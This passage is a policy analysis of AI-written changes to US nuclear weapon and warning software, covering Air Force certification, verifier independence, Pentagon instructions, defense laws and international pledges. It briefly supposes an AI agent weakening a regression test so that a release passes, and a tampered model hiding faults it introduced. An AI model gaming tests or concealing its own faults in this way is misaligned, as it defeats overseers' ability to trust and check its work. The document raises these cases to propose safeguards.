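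The developer and the verifiers need the same compiler for the bit-for-bit comparison, but they have no such reason to share a fault-finding tool. The NSCCA team must write its own procedures for finding sabotage, and two teams that ask the same model how to attack the switch reader will probably get similar lists of attacks. The developer could learn roughly what the verifiers would test by asking the model for a test plan, even if nobody had disclosed anything.

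A model used to both write and review code could also miss faults that it introduced. Someone who had tampered with the model could make this happen deliberately. To avoid this danger with compilers, the Air Force tells verifiers not to take theirs from the developer.

A verifier must complete a waiting period before joining the development team. If the verifiers fine-tuned a model on their own past work and the developer then used it, their methods would reach the developer immediately. The waiting period applies to people, so it would not cover the model, but the ban on sharing methods probably would.

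Developers and verifiers who use the same hosted model can therefore comply with the manual's wording and still defeat part of its purpose. Verifiers would be more independent if they used another company's model, and more independent still if they used a conventional tool.

### Does the blind-buy rule cover an AI translator?

When developers acquire tools that translate source code into machine or object code, they must guard against planted malicious code, for example through a blind buy that hides the tool's nuclear purpose.

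An AI tool that turns C into Ada translates one kind of source code into another, so the rule, read literally, does not cover it. The rule would cover an AI that produced machine code directly.

Treating the two differently makes some sense, because verifiers can read Ada much more easily than machine code and are more likely to notice something planted in it. But a small, deliberate error in source code can be hard to spot, and a seller who knew the customer could target a particular program with one. The reason for the rule therefore applies to an AI translator even if the wording does not, and a cautious program office would follow the rule.

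Acquiring a hosted service blind would be nearly impossible, because the seller could see every file the developer sent. A variable called "prearm" would reveal what the software is for. A model that the developer downloads and runs on an isolated computer is much easier to acquire blind, since the seller learns only that somebody downloaded it. The developer can also include its translation tools in a supply chain risk management plan, in which case the verifiers do not have to check how it acquired them.

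### Changes outside the nuclear critical code

An AI-written change to less critical software might get no independent check. If the Safety Center asks only for Nuclear Safety Regression Testing, which the developer can do itself, an AI agent could write the change, write new tests for it and run them.

The manual's exception for continuous delivery goes further. The independent team must review the overall process for the automatic regression tests, but not every change to it. An AI agent that could not get a release to pass might weaken a test, and no independent person would have to review the change.

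The possible harm is limited because this software can't send anything to the nuclear critical code, but a fault could still show the crew the wrong weapon status. The program office could reduce the risk with little effort by preventing the agent that writes the code from editing the existing tests.

### What the Pentagon requires of AI-written code

In February 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for AI coding tools to deploy across the department because its software workforce lacked standardized access to them, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks AI-Enabled Coding Tools*. The Pentagon's guidance for software teams, Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, warns that teams are adopting AI assistants and agents at a rate that "outpaces governance". It advises teams to define what each agent may do before it acts.

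Binding rules followed in September with the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), or Instruction 8430.01, which also promotes automated delivery pipelines. It applies to nearly all of the department's software, including national security systems. Under federal law, these include systems for the command and control of military forces, as well as equipment that is integral to a weapon, so the instruction should apply to both NC3 software and the software in nuclear weapon systems. It excludes research and prototype software until that software enters acquisition or operational use, and it has a procedure for exceptions.

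Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes the rules on AI:

- AI-generated code is "unverified input", and the developers remain fully accountable for it.
- It must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as handwritten code. Before adding it to a program, reviewers must look for security flaws, safety implications, logical errors and possible copyright or license problems.
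- A human must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to safety or security.
- Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets that they used to generate or test the software.
- Developers may put non-public code only into AI services that both run on the department's systems and have its approval.
- For approved services, contracts should guarantee that the supplier does not share government data and prompts or use them to train public or outside models.

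Harper mentions no exemption or additional step for nuclear systems, so a patch to certified nuclear software would have to satisfy both the instruction and the Air Force manual.

Human approval adds little for nuclear critical code, which an independent team already has to examine. It could matter much more for warning software, most of which needs no nuclear safety certification. If an AI tool rewrote the program that counts incoming missiles, the approval rule might be the most specific public safeguard on the AI's work. But the check could be weak, because the approver could belong to the developer's own team, and the rule applies only if somebody has classified the function as critical. If the 2007 rules on the missile warning network still apply, Strategic Command would also have to approve the change, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

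The record of models fills part of the gap in the Air Force manual. It would show which model a team used, but not necessarily which lines the model wrote or what the engineer asked it for.

The same requirement covers models that help test software, which creates a problem for independent verifiers. The record of which model they used goes into the software's evidence package. If the developer can read that package, it learns which model the verifiers used. Under the manual, that is probably verification data, which the verifiers may not share. They would then need a separate record that went only to the Safety Center.

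The limits on training also have a gap. They protect prompts from public and outside models, but do not clearly stop the department from training its own model on prompts from both the developer and the verifiers. An internal service could therefore break the separation between the two, even though it seems like the safest choice.

### US laws and presidential policy

Congress and the White House have addressed military AI more broadly, mainly through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, which became law in December 2024, specifically addresses AI and nuclear deterrence. The FY2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025, has several sections on assessing and securing AI. On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous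 weapons. The FY2027 provisions were still in draft in July 2026 and do not appear to have become law by December 5.

| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | Does it reach changes to software? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, FY2025 act | It is law, but it states a policy without creating a specific duty | Yes in principle, if a change weakens a nuclear safeguard |
| Sections 1512, 1513, 1532 and 1533, FY2026 act | Yes: the Defense Department and, through it, some contractors | Only through requirements for the AI tool |
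| NSPM-11 | Yes: federal agencies, but it gives nobody a right to sue | Only through requirements for the AI tool |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes: the Defense Department, which can grant waivers | Only for the software of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| FY2027 bills | Not yet | Mainly about the use of force, with some provisions on AI incidents |

**Section 1638** has the broadest wording on nuclear weapons. It states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether by affecting how weapon systems function, by affecting how forces validate communications from command authorities, or by weakening the principle that carrying out the President's decisions requires positive human action. An AI-written patch that removed one of the switch reader's checks would fall under the first of these, even if a human still made every decision about using the weapon. The section therefore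 covers software maintenance, but it contains no procedure, deadline or penalty, so a program office could not use it to work out how to approve the patch.

**The FY2026 act** regulates AI tools more than what they produce. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI systems the department uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The policy must address data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) and jailbreaks (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Section 1513 calls for security requirements in AI procurement. Section 1532 bans AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with limited waivers. The ban leaves developers fewer models to download for a blind buy.

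Section 1533 requires the department to assess its major AI systems, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A coding tool used by 30 engineers on one missile program could fall below that threshold. The assessment framework is not due until June 2027, and the assessments not until January 2028.

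Section 1503 of the same act requires the department to classify technical debt, the future cost of shortcuts in software development, and to consider it in funding decisions. This might help a program office justify refactoring old nuclear software, but it doesn't make certification any easier.

**NSPM-11** requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and requires agencies to test them. Agencies must also prevent companies from materially modifying, without the government's knowledge and approval, any AI system that US forces depend on for their missions. If a coding tool counts as such a system, its supplier could not quietly replace its underlying model, which would make records of model versions more trustworthy.

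Other parts of the memorandum encourage speed, telling agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", whereas the Air Force manual states a preference for mature tools. Basumallik and colleagues see a similar emphasis on speed in a January 2026 strategy memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which says "speed wins". Neither the memorandum nor the Hegseth memo appears to override the nuclear safety criteria, but they may make it harder for a program office to justify waiting until a model has a track record.

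The public text of NSPM-11 never mentions nuclear weapons. It rescinds President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and the associated guidance, including a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear weapons. The rescission seems to have ended the clearest public ban of this kind. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex by September 3, 2026, which might contain a replacement.

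Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires regression testing after a change to the software of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, to show that critical safety features still work. The directive does not regulate AI tools that edit code, because those tools are not weapons.

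The update that NSPM-11 ordered was also due by September 3. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described it as pending, and no reissued directive appears to be public. The FY2026 act tightened oversight of exceptions. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues give the time limit as 30 days.

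**The FY2027 bills** might eventually put more of that directive into law. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to write a policy that preserves human responsibility for the use of force, including procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and terminates it. The Senate version is more detailed, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports its approval in committee. The provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department are more relevant to software maintenance. Depending on the final wording, they could require a report when a coding agent damages a program or inserts a flaw.

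### What have the nuclear states promised?

General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help commanders make better decisions but must never make nuclear decisions for them. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions.

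The word "informing" extends the commitment to the warning system. An AI program that alone decided whether an attack was under way would conflict with the commitment even if the President still gave the order. But a human can remain in the loop while relying on software that an AI rewrote badly. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, people remained in the loop but received bad information.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had jointly committed to this in 2022, and their commitment also covers actions critical to informing and executing such decisions. Britain separately promised that year to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, however it used AI in its strategic systems. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither the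 US-Chinese statement nor the three-country commitment.

All of these are political commitments, not treaties. They give other countries no way to check whether a state is keeping its promise, and they set no conditions for AI-written code. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. For software, one such safeguard might be a promise that no AI-written change will enter a nuclear command system without approval from a qualified person who did not help write it. Other states could not easily verify that promise, but it would be specific enough for a government to audit its own compliance.

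### Do AI-written changes need new rules?

One view is that the Air Force's existing criteria are enough because they do not depend on who wrote the code. A prearm function that skips a check is dangerous whether a person or a model wrote it, and an NSCCA team already assumes that the author may be malicious. Special rules might also go out of date quickly, because AI coding tools have changed a lot since the Air Force last amended its manual in 2022.

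This is largely right for a small patch to nuclear critical code but less convincing elsewhere, because the criteria assume some things about programmers. The independence rules assume that the developer and the verifiers are different people with different knowledge, which may not be true if both rely on the same model. Regression testing has no independence requirement, so it relies on the developer's staff to test honestly. Most warning software is outside these criteria, so its AI-written changes would need some other safeguard.

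Others would argue that AI needs its own criteria and records of where each piece of code came from. The Pentagon has partly accepted this by requiring a record of models and versions. Such a record is very useful once somebody finds a fault, though it does not show that a patch is correct. If engineers later discovered that one model tends to delete the step that erases a prearm message from memory, program offices could use records of which functions that model edited to recheck those first. Without records, they might have to recheck everything that changed while the model was in use.

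The objection that AI rules go out of date applies mainly to rules about particular models or test scores. A few rules about the development process would probably last much longer:

- Record which model wrote or translated each change, and who approved it.
- Keep the verifiers' models and prompts separate from the developer's.
- Do not let the agent that writes a change alter the tests that judge it.
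- Treat an AI translator like a compiler when acquiring it.

Each of these rules closes a gap in the manual without requiring the Air Force to predict what AI will be able to do in five years. They would add paperwork, but very little compared with an NSCCA. Warning software would need equivalent rules from whoever approves its changes.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. Fail-safe reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of nuclear and related systems, meant to minimize the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the FY2022 defense act. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that human control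 over launch decisions is not a sufficient safeguard if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to question them.

A fail-safe review could cover the warning and communications software that nuclear safety certification mostly leaves out. It could also find problems that reviewing changes one at a time would miss, such as several contractors relying on the same AI model. The Air Force already reviews each nuclear weapon system as a whole, but a fail-safe review can examine the entire network and is supposed to be independent.

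The organization warns that governments may no longer be able to assume that they can adequately test AI. This is a serious concern for AI that operates inside a nuclear system, such as a model that interprets warning data. It applies less to AI that edits code, because the finished patch is ordinary code, which engineers can read, test and sometimes prove correct.

Fail-safe reviews are also too infrequent to replace checks on individual changes. If a review happened every five years and a program released four updates a year, as many as 20 releases could enter service between reviews. Reviewers would also depend on developers' provenance records to know where AI had been used, because they could not reliably tell from the finished code.
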